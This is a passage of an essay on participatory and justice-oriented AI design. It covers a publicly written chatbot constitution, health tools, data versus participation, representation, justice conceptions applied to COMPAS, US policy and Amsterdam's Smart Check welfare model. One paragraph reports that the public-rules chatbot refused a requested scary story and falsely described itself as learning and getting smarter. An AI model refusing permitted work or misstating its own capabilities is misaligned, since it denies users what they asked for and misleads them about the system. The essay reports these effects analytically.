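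The public's final list had 75 rules, and roughly half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's list. The public emphasised objectivity and easily understood answers more than Anthropic did. It also added a rule to be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. That rule had no close match in Anthropic's list or among the researchers' starting statements, which is direct evidence that participants can notice something developers have missed.

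The public's final constitution also left out the researchers' starting statements about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and correcting historical injustices. It had no rules about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer countries, whereas Anthropic's had four. An advocate of design justice could reasonably object that a process open to everyone had removed the commitments that mattered most to people with less power.

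The two models had the same training apart from their constitutions. They did almost equally well on a test of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both did not rate either as significantly more helpful.

Raters also compared how harmful the models' answers were. The scores differed by 22 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, which means the higher-scoring model wins about 53% of comparisons. The measure appears as "harmfulness" in the paper's table but "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model's answers raters judged less harmful.

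The largest difference was on BBQ, a test of stereotypes whose questions lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a model might be told that a blind man and a sighted man applied for a job, then be asked which one was bad at it. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The model with the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and disability, and improved comparatively more on disability.

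If the two models were equally biased and the nine results were independent, the public's model would do better in all nine categories only about once in 512 attempts, or (½)⁹. But the results are probably not independent, because a model that answers "I can't tell" more often would do better in every category. The public's rules required the model to stay objective and avoid giving information it was unsure of. On a separate set of political questions, this model declined to give an opinion more often.

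The test also checks only whether a model repeats stereotypes about disabled people, not whether disabled people get useful answers. A chatbot could pass every question about blind job applicants and still describe images too badly for a blind user to rely on it. Huang and colleagues did not break down the public's votes or the raters' judgements by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

It is also hard to say what caused the improvement. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, notes that nobody had yet studied how closely models trained on them follow particular principles. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly either. The two lists differed in length, tone and repetition as well as in who wrote them, and the researchers trained one model on each. Anthropic could also have written the disability rule itself and perhaps got the same result. The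 experiment therefore tests the public's rules, and it supports public participation only to the extent that the developers would not have thought of those rules themselves.

Some rules had odd effects. A rule to choose the least scary response apparently led the model to refuse to tell a scary story when asked for one. Another rule favoured answers that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as getting smarter, whereas the model with Anthropic's rules correctly said that new information did not change its knowledge. The participants had voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples and letting them discuss the rules in future.

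### Health tools in 2026

Recent work on health tools offers more recommendations than comparisons. For *Operationalizing Digital Health Equity in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aids*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 older patients, eight health professionals and ten medical students in Hong Kong, and examined 13 earlier reviews. They were preparing to develop an AI tool to help older people with diabetes or high blood pressure take part in decisions about their treatment.

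Their first recommendation is to design such tools with the people who will use them. They had not built one yet, and they call for studies to test prototypes and measure the effects on equity. They did not assess the quality of the earlier reviews because they were not trying to establish what works.

The interviews uncovered obstacles that a usability test would probably miss. One patient described waiting an hour for a consultation of five or six minutes. Another said that doctors get annoyed by too many questions. Software that helps patients prepare good questions will achieve little if the doctor has no time to answer them. This supports asking patients early, although designers can learn about such obstacles through interviews without sharing decisions with patients.

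In *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design*, Martens, Bakunda and colleagues (2026) argue that patients should help develop models that predict outcomes such as death or length of stay in hospital. They cite an earlier project in which a patient adviser pointed out something the researchers had not considered, that a prediction might depend on whether people take their prescribed medicine.

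Such an omission could easily affect some groups more than others. Patients who can't afford their medicine may take less of it, and a model that assumes everyone follows the prescription would then underestimate their risk. Researchers could test whether the patient's suggestion helped by training the model with and without the extra information and comparing its errors for richer and poorer patients. Martens and colleagues report no such test in their commentary.

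The two reviews from October 2026, on clinical AI and on AI for disabled people, don't fill the gap either, because they mainly recorded whether people took part and what they did.

### Better data as a rival explanation

A sceptic could accept that designers neglect some groups but still doubt that participation is the best remedy. For example, the hospital robot's developers could improve its detection of wheelchairs with more images and separate tests, without holding any workshops.

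Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, provide the best evidence for this view. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from details on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

- Some engineers received biased training data, in which the sample was unrepresentative in a realistic way.
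- Others received data without this problem.
- A third group received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting unrepresentative samples.

Employers often have biased data of this kind because they only know how well the people they hired perform. In the experiment, the researchers had real test scores for everyone, so they could check all 8.2 million predictions. They also changed the gender on otherwise identical applications to see whether the prediction changed.

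Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers who received better data also worked harder, which accounted for about a third of the improvement. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic, but did not reduce bias much. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it.

The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups wrote less biased programs. This casts doubt on whether companies can fix biased software just by hiring a more diverse team. The study is less informative about race than about gender, since only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino.

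Mixed teams had a different advantage. Men's programs tended to make the same errors as other men's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's removed more of the error than averaging two men's. If two programs have errors of equal variance σ² and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is:

σ² × (1 + *ρ*) ÷ 2

For example, averaging cuts the variance by 20% if the correlation is 0.6 and by half if there is no correlation. A varied team can therefore be more accurate even if no member is less biased than anyone else.

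Comparing data across groups can also reveal problems without a participatory process. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues analysed code reviews at Google by gender and found that women did about 25% fewer than men. One cause was software that recommended reviewers and amplified people's tendency to choose men. A small change began to narrow the gap.

However, Cowgill and colleagues did not test participation by affected people. Their engineers differed in gender and race, but job applicants had no part in the work, and nobody had a chance to question whether employers should predict maths scores at all. The task also had a known right answer for every person, whereas there is no known right answer for how long a tenant with a dripping tap should wait so that a plumber can reach a flood.

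To separate the effects of data and participation, researchers would need to vary both. In an invented experiment with the hospital robot, the share of wheelchair users it fails to detect might be:

| | Ordinary data | Representative data |
|---|---|---|
| Without participation | 20% | 8% |
| With participation | 17% | 6% |

Better data alone would have achieved an improvement of 12 percentage points, but researchers who compared only the first version with the last would attribute the full 14-point improvement to participation. This mistake is easy to make because participatory projects often improve their data and their process together.

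Participation, though, is sometimes how developers get better data, as it was for World Wide Dishes. At Te Hiku Media, the engineers knew which recordings to add only because language specialists had noticed the fault with northern pronunciation. Testing by group would have revealed the fault only if someone had already thought to separate speakers by dialect.

Representative data also can't supply information that nobody recorded. A hospital could add thousands of records from poorer patients, but if none of those records shows whether the patients took their medicine, the model still can't use that information. Someone has to realise that the information is missing, as the patient adviser did.

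The sceptic is probably right about problems that developers already understand and can measure, such as failures to detect wheelchairs. Involving affected people is more likely to help when developers do not know what is going wrong or have chosen the wrong thing to measure. No study has yet tested this distinction directly.

### What participation costs

Researchers measure the drawbacks of participation even less often than its benefits. In the library experiments, all the teams worked for the same length of time, so the drawbacks of involving users were having to recruit them and getting ideas that the judges thought were harder to carry out. The judges scored feasibility from a plan, and nobody calculated what the ideas would cost to build.

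Tian and colleagues paid 33 people HK$100 (about US$13) each for an interview, or HK$3,300 in total. This is very little compared with the cost of developing a medical AI system, but long projects are more demanding. A participant in the workshops behind *Co-Producing AI* said that monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. The paper does not estimate these costs. If a project does not cover them, participants have to, and people with young children or little money are the most likely to drop out.

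Public votes can also take a lot of time. If each of the 38,252 votes on the chatbot's rules took ten seconds, participants spent about 106 hours voting, not including the time they spent writing statements. Working by hand, two researchers then split the statements into separate ideas and three merged the duplicates. That is still much less work than running citizens' meetings for 1,002 people, but the participants had no chance to discuss anything.

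A company that cares only about error rates needs to know whether $10,000 would reduce errors more if spent on workshops or on recordings and separate tests for small groups. Nobody can tell without costs and results from the same project.

### Grading the evidence

The strength of the evidence depends on which result someone wants from collaborative design.

| Result | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
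| Usability | GenderMag at Google and Microsoft; co-design teams at libraries | Moderate for designing with neglected users in mind, weak for sharing decisions with them |
| Acceptance | WeBuildAI; ratings of the chatbot with public rules | Weak |
| Accuracy across groups | Stereotype test of the chatbot; the experiment with 400 engineers | Weak for participation, moderate for better data |
| Control by the community | Te Hiku Media; the review of 80 projects by Delgado and colleagues | Strong that it is possible, and that few published projects provide it |

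The best studies of usability used personas, and the library study produced only ideas. Robot projects such as the feeding arm produced working machines but included no comparison. It is still reasonable to expect that people who use a product for hours will find faults its designers missed. It is doubtful whether those people need a share in the decisions for designers to fix the faults.

Participation may make a system more acceptable mainly to those who took part. WeBuildAI's participants thought its way of allocating food was fairer, but they had helped to create it. The people who rated the chatbots judged only the answers, and they did not find the public's version more helpful. If participation has little effect on other people's views, a company could not expect involving 1,002 volunteers to make its chatbot more acceptable to millions of users.

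Accuracy across groups matters most for inclusion, but there is the least evidence on how participation affects it. No study described here compared error rates for neglected groups in the same working system built with and without their participation. This doesn't show that participation fails, but a company should not assume that a series of workshops has made its product fair, and it still has to test the product on each group.

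Control is easier to assess because it does not require an experiment. It is enough to check who can change or block a system and whether they have ever done so. Te Hiku's language specialists have this power and have used it. The Americans who wrote rules for the chatbot influenced its behaviour, but the researchers decided which statements to remove, how to count the votes and how many rules to keep.

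## Who speaks for the people affected, and whose idea of justice counts

The researchers who asked 1,002 Americans to write rules for a chatbot screened out anyone who had not recently read about and discussed generative AI. This probably excluded many people whom chatbots will affect but who had never thought much about them. Every participatory project involves choices like this, which can shape the result before design begins.

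### How people get into the room

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects found their participants. Researchers usually did the recruiting, most often through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. They mainly looked for people who would use the system to make decisions, or who would supply and label its data. Some teams deliberately left a group out. The developers of one tool for health workers, for example, did not recruit patients. Many papers gave too little detail about recruitment for anyone to judge it.

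Kim and colleagues also interviewed five AI researchers, who all relied heavily on personal contacts. Approaching strangers worked less well. A colleague of one interviewee emailed dozens of local nonprofits, but no collaborations followed. Another interviewee kept making cold calls because using only friendly contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". A third left out a whole group of affected people because getting approval to include them could have added years to the study.

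Mistrust is another obstacle. One interviewee said that researchers work "in the wake of" whatever their university has previously done to a community. The study included no interviews with community groups, so it provides more evidence about why researchers struggle to recruit than about why people turn them down.

Recruiting through an organisation makes sense, because it already has people's trust and knows how to reach them. But its staff may have different priorities from the people they speak for. Spokespeople have a stronger claim to represent a group if its members chose them and can replace them, as in a union. A charity's director may be well informed and sincere without having that mandate.

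An open invitation avoids spokespeople but attracts an unusual set of volunteers. Suppose the housing association emails 1,000 tenants about its repair tool, and 200 of them struggle with written English. If 5% of the other 800 reply but only 1% of the 200 do, the association gets 42 volunteers, of whom two struggle with English. If it then picks 12 of the 42 at random, the chance that it picks neither of those two is:

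(30 ÷ 42) × (29 ÷ 41) ≈ 51%

A fifth of the tenants would then have nobody like them on the panel about half the time, even though the association invited everyone and drew names fairly. *Power to the People?* lists the people such invitations typically miss: the very worst-off, those who read poorly, those short of time and those outside the right networks. These are often the people who should lead under design justice.

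The association could phone people, pay them and reserve three of the 12 seats for tenants who struggle with English. This would correct the numbers, but those three tenants might still disagree with many of the 200.

Organisers also have to choose between hearing from more people and working with the same people for longer. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops on AI agents, with eight, six and 43 participants. In the first two, members of the public invented 14 agents, using materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. In the third, officials, industry experts and others assessed whether some of these agents could work. Each workshop had new participants, so more people were heard, but the inventors were not there to answer the experts. Schneiders and colleagues now think it may be better to keep the same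 people involved throughout.

### Stand-ins, human and simulated

When affected people are hard to reach, designers often ask someone else to speak for them. Delgado and colleagues found that educators had played children to help design a robot's interactions with them, and actors had played patients for a project on a health counselling bot. They also found a company that asked employees to represent their own demographic groups. The interviewee who described this admitted that technology workers are "strange in different ways", but thought they could still point out things that would be obvious to anyone with the same upbringing.

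People who speak for those affected can catch obvious mistakes, but they are less reliable on questions of value, such as how much privacy to give up for a better service. A teacher who knows how a class usually behaves may still not know what a child would rather hide from teachers.

*Design Practices* goes further and counts focus groups and much of participatory design as "stand-in strategies", because designers often use them to learn about people who are not really part of the team. This groups very different methods together, since a member of a focus group, unlike an invented persona, can tell designers they are wrong.

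Software can also stand in for the people affected, like the voting models that WeBuildAI's participants trained and checked themselves. Delgado and colleagues note that some researchers have begun to use language models to generate answers that users might give in an interview.

A language model simulating a wheelchair user is a less legitimate representative than a WeBuildAI model, because it has learned from text by and about many people and no particular person has checked its answers. Its errors may also be worst for groups who have written little online, though designers would have to test this.

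Simulated participants are awkward to test because designers need real participants to compare them with. If the two groups agree on 18 of 20 questions about a hospital robot, that is encouraging, but designers still don't know which simulated answers to trust when they ask about a new feature. Simulated participants could help a team improve its questions before it takes up real people's time, but they cannot agree to a risk on anyone's behalf, however realistic they sound.

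### Participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that claim to share decisions with participants but do so badly, or that use participants' input to support decisions already made. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers about it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, which distinguishes three kinds of participation.

Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people label images for pay, or classify photos to prove to a website that they are human, and companies use the results to improve their models. Many of these people never agreed to help and receive nothing for it. In participation as consultation, designers ask for opinions in short episodes. For example, some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but experts may hold these workshops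 without acting on what they hear. Participation as justice means a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

All three can be legitimate if organisers describe them honestly. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask people for consent and offer them pay when their activity trains a model, and to fit each consultation to its setting. They are pessimistic about justice in commercial AI, where they think "design justice" can "almost be seen as an oxymoron".

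The problem of who speaks for the people affected is older than AI. *Power to the People?* describes how British colonial rulers in Africa in the 1920s governed through local chiefs, which let them claim that local people took part in government. It also shows that outsiders can exploit even a project that shares power. In the Masakhane community, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised their own research on translating African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced 46 benchmarks for testing translation. A company could still use their data to build a profitable product and give nothing back. To prevent this, the community would need control over the data, as Te Hiku Media has, since fairer workshops would not stop the company.

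Some practitioners, such as an industry researcher who settled for two hours of someone's time, say that limited participation is better than none. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees thought that even a small, biased sample of the group they had left out would have been better than nobody.

This is a good argument when the aim is to find faults, but a bad one when an organisation wants to claim consent. A single wheelchair user can show that a robot's screen is too high, even if she represents nobody else. But if the housing association consults 12 tenants and then tells the other 988 that "tenants chose this system", it makes it harder for them to object. Delgado and colleagues add that a weak process can take the place of a stronger one.

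*Power to the People?* argues that even good participation cannot replace democratic politics. When a system, such as police software, involves the coercive power of the state, private workshops do not make its use legitimate.

### A model with a billion users

Unlike the hospital, which can at least list the people who use its corridors, the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list everyone the model will affect, because other companies will build it into products that don't exist yet.

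*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways outsiders can influence foundation models. Some people rank pairs of answers, which developers use in training. Others propose rules, or try to make the model misbehave so that developers can fix the problem. In nearly all cases, the developer still decided what to do with the results. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much influence affected communities can have over a model meant for almost everyone.

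They give two reasons. Companies own most of the largest models and have little incentive to share control. Participants also have to discuss the model in the abstract, so they can't use much of what they know. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but her experience is much less useful if a developer asks her whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

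Small groups have an additional problem. If a model has a billion users, a group that makes up one user in 1,000 has a million members. The chance that a random panel of 1,000 users includes none of them is:

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A developer could recruit more people from small groups, but would first have to decide which of thousands of possible groups to include.

Even a very large group can be represented. More than 600 million people voted in India's 2024 general election. Those voters could remove their government, but people who join a company's consultation cannot remove its managers. The comparison supports Suresh and colleagues' point about control more than their point about scale.

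They propose adding participation at two other levels. The "subfloor" would sit between the general model and each product, and organisations in one field, such as healthcare, would share data, tests and rules there. The "surface", above the subfloor, is where people would decide about a particular use.

One of their examples is software that listens to medical appointments and writes notes. At the subfloor, patient organisations would collect recordings of different dialects and accents, identify risks such as poor care for Black mothers, and help adapt and test a shared speech model. At the surface, a hospital's patients and staff would use the results to decide whether they want the software. No hospital would have to collect every dialect itself, and patients would be discussing something they understand.

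The subfloor could also pressure the company that makes the general model. In another example, a media union negotiates payment for all its members' articles, because a single journalist has little bargaining power.

This is the most convincing answer to the problem of scale, but the examples are hypothetical. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unclear who was responsible for a harmful error: the company behind the general model, the patient organisations or the hospital. The proposal also gives more work to groups that may already be short of time and money. And if the company replaces its model, the patient organisations will have to repeat their tests.

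The proposal also does little for people who contribute to a model without using any product built on it, such as someone whose old forum posts end up in the training data. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, call people with this indirect relationship to a model "secondary stakeholders". They argue that meaningful participation requires people to be informed, then to consent, and then to have some power over the outcome. They doubt that accepting a website's terms of service achieves even the first two.

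They also ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in AI that is open to the public. If so, the word no longer helps a developer decide whom to invite. Developers may need to let everyone refuse to supply data but invite a smaller group to shape each use.

### A seat for everyone, or more power for some

A perfectly representative group still has to decide how much each member's interests count. In multi-stakeholder design, organisers include representatives of every interest and look for a solution they can all accept. Advocates of design justice object that this leaves unequal power in place.

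Gentrification is a clear example of this disagreement. Richer people move into a poorer neighbourhood, rents rise, and long-standing residents have to leave. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) discusses a 2019 study by Corbett and Loukissas on how websites such as Yelp, Nextdoor and Zillow contribute to gentrification. Reviews and property listings may describe an area as "up-and-coming" while the people who live there can no longer afford it.

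Imagine a city wants to design a fairer neighbourhood website. It invites two landlords, two estate agents, two shop owners, two new residents and two long-standing tenants. The tenants want each listing to show how much the rent has risen. The landlords and estate agents object, the others don't much care, and the proposal fails.

More seats would help the tenants, but only to a limited extent. If the talks fail, landlords can keep raising rents while tenants have to find somewhere else to live. The landlords can therefore wait, and the tenants may accept a poor compromise.

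*Design Practices* instead advises, "Don't start by building a new table; start by coming to the table." Under this approach, the long-standing tenants would lead the design team or have a formal way to hold it accountable.

Supporters of the multi-stakeholder approach can reply that the landlords own the flats and the council controls the budget, so a plan made without them may never be carried out, as happened with UTOPIA's plan for reorganising newspaper work. Long-standing residents also disagree among themselves. Those who own their homes may welcome rising prices, so someone has to decide who speaks for the neighbourhood.

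A compromise would be to let tenants set the website's aims, then negotiate with the others over how to achieve them. This would give tenants more influence while acknowledging that they don't control everything. Whether they deserve that extra influence depends on what justice requires.

### Six ideas of justice

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka argue that researchers who design for justice often do not say which kind they mean. Their "Map of Justice", which builds on work by the philosopher Matti Häyry, sets out six conceptions of justice from Western thought. These differ on who has a claim, to what, and on what basis.

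| Conception | On what basis? | Who? | To what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Achievement in the market | Individuals in a society | Material goods |
| Socialism | Individual need, usually assessed collectively | Individuals in a society | Material goods |
| Fundamental rights | Being human | Everyone | Rights, liberties and capabilities |
| Utilitarianism | Need, measured impersonally | Everyone | Well-being |
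| Communitarianism | Achievement by a community's own values | Members of that community | Well-being |
| Social justice | Needs that groups define for themselves | Members of those groups | Rights, liberties and capabilities |

Design justice fits best in the last row because its advocates want marginalised groups to define their own needs. Like the fundamental rights conception, it is concerned with rights and participation, but the two can differ on power. In the gentrification example, a defender of equal rights would remove whatever stops tenants from using the website and then give everyone the same voice, while an advocate of social justice would give more voice to the tenants who might lose their homes.

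The map simplifies a great deal. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka divide the six conceptions into those based on achievement and those based on need, and they put fundamental rights under achievement. This is strained, because people have these rights without having to achieve anything. They also acknowledge leaving out non-Western ideas of justice. The three questions are still useful, because a design team can answer them without accepting the map.

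### What a fair COMPAS would do

COMPAS is a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to help American judges decide whom to lock up. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica argued that it was biased against Black defendants. Much of the debate that followed was about its errors, and people can disagree about whether errors are fair even when they agree on the numbers. Consider an invented tool and two groups:

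| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk and rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |

The label is equally reliable for both groups, because 60% of the people who receive it in each group are later rearrested. The tool also correctly labels 60% of the people in each group who are later rearrested. But among people who are not rearrested, it wrongly labels 40% of group A (200 of 500) and only 10% of group B (80 of 800). The tool cannot equalise all three measures as long as it makes mistakes and the groups' rearrest rates differ.

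The rearrest figures may themselves be unfair. If police watch group A more closely, its members are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka trace COMPAS's uneven errors to such records, which turn a group's existing disadvantage into a higher risk score.

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka then ask why COMPAS should predict reoffending at all. Prediction makes most sense to a utilitarian, who would compare the harm of detaining someone with the harm of releasing them. If a new offence would do 100 units of harm and detention does 40, a court should detain only people whose risk of reoffending is above 40%. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka think COMPAS comes closest to this conception of justice, although it estimates only the harms of release. A consistent utilitarian would therefore criticise it too, because people can lose their jobs and homes when they are detained.

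Instead of a prediction tool, a defender of fundamental rights might build software that records a court's reasons for detaining defendants and helps them contest those reasons. Defendants must be able to challenge the reasons for their detention, and while they can dispute what they are accused of doing, they cannot dispute a statistical prediction of what they will do.

A socialist system would assess what defendants and their families need, such as care for a child whose single parent is in custody. A capitalist system would put a price on release, as American courts already do with bail. Communitarians would take the standards from the community concerned, perhaps through sentencing circles, in which members help decide how to respond to a crime. From the social justice perspective, the groups that suffer most from the tool's errors should help decide what it measures and whether courts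 use it.

The comparison explains why a more accurate COMPAS would satisfy some critics and not others. It doesn't show which critics are right, and Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka deliberately don't choose between the six conceptions.

They also apply the three questions to Robots for Social Justice, a framework under which engineers should think about a community before they think about a robot. It gives the most detail about who should benefit, namely specific communities. It gives less detail about what these communities should receive, mentioning opportunities such as health and education as well as fewer risks. It doesn't specify a basis for distributing these things, although its definition of engineering for social justice includes "equitable distribution".

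Suppose a hospital's robot can work for 12 hours a day and three wards want it. The surgical ward paid for it, the geriatric ward has the worst staff shortage, and the maternity ward would save the most walking per hour of use. Engineers could give all 12 hours to any one ward, or four hours to each, and call any of these choices equitable. They should say which rule they are using and why, though they need not use the same rule in every hospital.

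### Objections to favouring particular groups

Many liberals object to giving someone more say in a design process because of the group they belong to, since they believe that people have equal rights as individuals. Groups also contain very different people. A wealthy disabled lawyer may have more influence over a hospital than a cleaner who has no disability. If designers want to help people with little power, they could look at each person's circumstances.

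Advocates of design justice can agree about the lawyer, because intersectionality is meant to take account of several kinds of advantage and disadvantage at once. They would add that equal treatment does little to help if the design already favours some people, as the airport scanner's two buttons did. This is a strong argument for changing the scanner, but a weaker one for giving transgender travellers more votes on everything about it.

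Utilitarians may object to putting the most marginalised group first, because they count everyone's well-being equally and the biggest gain may lie outside that group. Suppose the hospital robot's engineers can only afford to stop it missing either 50 people with mobility aids or 70 people walking unaided. If all misses are equally harmful, utilitarians would say the engineers should prevent the 70 misses.

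But the misses are probably not equally harmful. If being hit is twice as bad for someone with a walker, preventing 50 misses involving people with walkers does as much good as preventing 100 involving other people. Utilitarians will therefore often favour disadvantaged people without giving them priority in principle. Advocates of design justice would ask who decided that the harm was twice as bad, and would want disabled patients to help set the number. A utilitarian could welcome their knowledge but would still want to check it against injury records. The two would disagree if helping people without walkers really did produce the larger total benefit.

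People who value free exchange can object that a company should be able to sell whatever customers choose to buy, and that its owners should make the decisions because they risk their own money. On this view, if the company neglects a group, a competitor can profit by serving it, and customers don't need to attend workshops to make their preferences known.

Customer pressure sometimes works, but it can produce shallow changes. *Design Practices* describes how the dating app Tinder responded to users in 2016 by letting them display more gender identities, but the settings that determined who saw whom still offered only men and women. Markets also do little for people who never buy the product, so the objection is much stronger for a dating app than for a hospital robot or a court's risk score.

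### "Woke AI" and US federal policy

The US federal government has taken a side in part of this dispute. In executive orders signed in January 2025, President Trump told agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts as far as the law allowed, and to require contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. That April, the National Science Foundation, a major funder of computing research, began cancelling grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Courts later blocked some of the cancellations.

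The order that deals most directly with AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, and its list of objectionable concepts includes intersectionality, one of the foundations of design justice.

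The July order covers only language models that federal agencies buy, so it does not apply to a private hospital's delivery robot. It does not prohibit companies from designing with disabled people or measuring errors for each group. It also allows a model to express ideological judgements when a user asks for them or can readily see that the developer has included them.

It could still influence developers who want government customers. A rule that a chatbot should be accessible to people with disabilities would be hard to call partisan, but a company would take more of a risk in adopting a rule to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. The funding decisions probably matter more for academic researchers, because long partnerships with communities depend on grants.

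Supporters of the policy can defend it on liberal grounds, arguing that the government should treat people as individuals and buy neutral tools. Advocates of design justice would reply that a model trained on unequal data is already biased, and that leaving it uncorrected is also a choice. On Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka's account, neither position is neutral about justice.

The two critics also worry about pressure within universities. If most researchers in a field share one idea of justice, those who disagree may keep quiet, which makes the agreement look wider than it is. They cite a study of political scientists that found this in both left-leaning and right-leaning settings, although nobody has shown that it happens among designers. One of them also warns against exporting American assumptions to countries with different histories and institutions. For example, a Danish union and an American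 tenants' group may both want more control over technology, but they have very different legal rights.

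## Whether the people affected can stop a system, and what the law gives them

People can do a lot to improve a system through persuasion, but to stop it they need either the agreement of whoever can cancel it or a right they can enforce. Advocates of design justice think the people affected should sometimes have the power to stop a system, because some systems do harm however carefully designers build them.

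The best-known refusals have come from technology workers. In 2018, under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt, employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies protested against contracts with the US military, police and immigration authorities. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Google needed its employees, which gave them leverage that the people filmed by the drones lacked.

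### A choice missing from the agenda

Suppose seven of the housing association's 12 tenants would rather hire two more dispatchers than use the repair tool on any of its three settings. They vote only on the settings, eight of the 12 pick the loosest one, and the association announces that tenants chose it by two to one. Every option was a version of the tool, so a better facilitator would not have helped. None of the 80 published research projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants rule out AI either.

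Organisers also tend to interpret an objection as a request for changes. If a tenant says that software should not be used to assess whether her ceiling is dangerous, the designers may respond by adding a clearer explanation of the assessment.

Adding "none of these" to the list of options takes almost no effort, provided the organisers say beforehand what they will do if it wins. They need to ask people to choose before anyone has paid for a working model.

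### Objections to a veto

One objection is that refusing a system also denies it to people it would have helped. Supporters of refusal reply that the system should be compared with whatever else the money could buy, such as the two dispatchers. They can also argue that the benefits and harms often fall on different people, so a large total benefit does not by itself make the harm acceptable.

A veto could also let a few people block something that many want. If 20 groups each held a veto and had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a project, at least one would object 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), and few projects would go ahead. This is a convincing argument against giving every group a veto over everything, but it is weaker against a veto limited to serious harms, or an objection that forces elected councillors to take a public vote.

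The objection that somebody else will build the system anyway has some historical support. Palantir later took on work for Project Maven, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. But whether the objection holds depends on who controls the use of a system. No rival can screen Amsterdam's welfare applicants if the city decides not to, and a company whose robots run on pavements cannot easily move its business off them.

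### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

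In 2019 the city began to develop Smart Check, a model that would take over the first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did, and save €2.4 million a year. It also had in mind a national scandal in which Dutch authorities, using an algorithm to create risk profiles, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

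The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and how many addresses the city had on file for them. The designers left out gender and nationality, avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity, and chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. Applicants who scored above 0.56 would be referred to the investigators.

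The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists who obtained the code, gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
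| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure to spread needless investigations evenly.

To close the gap, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had warranted investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. The team did the reverse for cases that had not warranted investigation. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrong flags, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

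Amsterdam also consulted the people Smart Check would screen. Its Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented the plan to the Council in autumn 2021. After hearing its criticisms, they reduced the number of variables and removed age.

In March 2022, however, the Council advised the city to stop Smart Check rather than improve it, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The low rate matters because a tool can wrongly flag more people than it correctly catches. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications, 30 of them fraudulent, a tool that caught 24 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 970 would send 121 people to the investigators, 97 of whom had not committed fraud.

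The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead. The city had treated the Council's advice as a list of corrections. Elected councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

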